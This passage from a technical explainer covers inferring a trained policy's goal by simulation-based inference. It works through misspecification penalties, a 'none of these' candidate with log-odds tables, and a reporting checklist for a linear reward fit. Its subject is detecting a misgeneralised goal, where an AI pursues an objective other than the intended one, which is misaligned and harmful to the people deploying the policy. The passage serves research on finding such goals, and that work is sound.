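In simulated tests, they contaminated 10% or 20% of the data with results from a different parameter value. In a model of population growth, ordinary neural posterior estimation drifted outside the prior's range, but the penalized method stayed near the true value. They also fitted a model of radio signals to real measurements. The distance between the predictions and the data was 0.11 with ordinary training, 0.09 with a method that uses an error model, and 0.03 with the penalty. But the data had several peaks that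 none of the methods reproduced, because the radio model can't produce them.

This should worry someone inferring a goal, because the feature that no candidate can produce may be the evidence of the misgeneralised goal. Suppose the analyst fits weights for red and cross to the four-object policy using three statistics:

| Statistic | Policy | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| How often red beats blue | 72.5% | 72.5% |
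| How often crosses beat rings | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Red's success rate among crosses minus its rate among rings | 45 points | 0 points |

No linear reward can match the third statistic, so a strong enough penalty would remove it. The fit to the other two is perfect, so a predictive check on them would find no problem. The analyst would report that red things and crosses have equal weight in the policy's goal, after discarding the only statistic that contradicts this.

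Huang and colleagues tested contaminated data sets in which most of the data came from a true parameter value that the inference could recover. No such value exists when the goal is missing from the space. They also chose λ using extra data simulated from the true parameters, which an analyst who doesn't know the goal doesn't have.

But some mismatches come from the simulator and should be discounted. For example, a statistic of jumping skill could count against every candidate only because the new agents trained on more varied levels. Kelly and colleagues distinguish relevant misfit from irrelevant misfit, such as an artefact of data collection. They also describe methods that let an expert exclude misleading statistics.

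An engineer who knows the original reward can repeat the earlier comparison one statistic at a time, using agents trained on that reward in the original levels. If these agents match the policy on a statistic but the agents trained on the candidates don't, the statistic is probably evidence about the goal and should stay. Otherwise, it is safest to drop it only when there is a plausible explanation unrelated to goals, and to show the results with and without it.

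### Adding "none of these"

An analyst can add a candidate called "none of these" and compute its posterior probability, but has to supply a predictive distribution for it. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the observed behaviour under each candidate, and "none of these" doesn't specify that probability by itself.

One choice is to assume that each pair of objects has its own unknown choice rate q, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the policy picks the first object k times out of n, the probability of the full record is

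$$p(x \mid \text{none}) = \prod_{\text{pairs}} \int_0^1 q^{k}(1-q)^{n-k}\,dq = \prod_{\text{pairs}} \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}$$

The table compares this with two alternatives for the four-object policy. It assumes equal priors and 100 choices from each pair, with observed rates of exactly 95% and 50%. Positive log-odds favour "none of these".

| What "none of these" predicts | Log-odds against the linear fit | Log-odds against "the red cross is good" |
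|---|---|---|
| Random choices | −89 | −148 |
| An unknown rate for each pair | 44 | −15 |
| Exactly the rates observed | 59 | 0 |

Defining "none of these" as random choice works poorly here, because it then loses heavily to a wrong candidate. Defining it by copying the observed rates is no better, because it can then never lose. With ordinary sampling variation, it would beat even the right goal by about 3 on average. Defining it as an unknown rate for each pair works well in this example, since it then beats the linear fit but loses to the right goal.

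The success of "none of these" depends on the amount of data. With 10 choices from each pair, it would be about level with the linear fit on average. With enough data, it would beat any candidate that was even slightly wrong. The prior matters less, since lowering the prior odds of "none of these" from even to 1 in 20 would reduce its log-odds by only about 3.

Bobu and colleagues' algorithm for learning from corrections includes a similar option. If the robot's features can't explain a correction, they assume that its effect on those features follows a bell curve centered on the robot's planned movement. A narrow curve gives small effects a high probability and large ones a very low probability, so its width affects which corrections the robot treats as unexplained. To relate β to explained and unexplained corrections, they used interactions in which they had told people what to correct,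 and so knew whether the robot's features could explain it. An analyst could use planted goals in the same way, adjusting the predictive distribution until "none of these" usually wins when the planted goal is missing from the candidates and loses when it is present.

If the inference loop has no likelihood, the "none of these" option also needs a simulator. The analyst could give each object a random value and train agents on those rewards, but this amounts to adding a broad family of candidates. That family would still miss a policy that alternates colours.

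### What to report

Suppose the analyst has run out of training budget and has to publish the linear fit. A useful report would include at least the following:

| Item | Entry for the linear fit |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis space | One weight for red and one for cross, with no products and no dependence on earlier choices |
| Tests | All six pairs, 100 choices each, with one observed policy |
| Absolute fit | Wrong by 25 percentage points on two pairs, 20 on two others and 5 on another |
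| Rival candidates | "Red is good", "crosses are good" and "all objects equal" all fit worse; adding red × cross fits every pair, but nobody has tested it on new ones |
| Not checked | Other colours and shapes, more than two objects at once, and whether the order of choices matters |

The report should also name the prior, the levels used to train the new agents, the statistics, the distance measure, any statistics the analyst dropped, and any adjustments or error model. To show absolute fit, it should give the separate errors as well as an average. It also helps to show how much agents trained on the same reward differ from one another.

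The analyst should list every candidate that doesn't fit significantly worse than the best-fitting one, and describe a situation where optimizing them would lead to different behavior. If the analyst added a candidate after seeing a failure, they should report which tests they ran before adding it and which they ran after.

The list of unchecked situations should start with those that will occur where people use the policy. If there will be green objects there, the note "not tested on green objects" is more useful to a reader than a more precise estimate of the weight on red.
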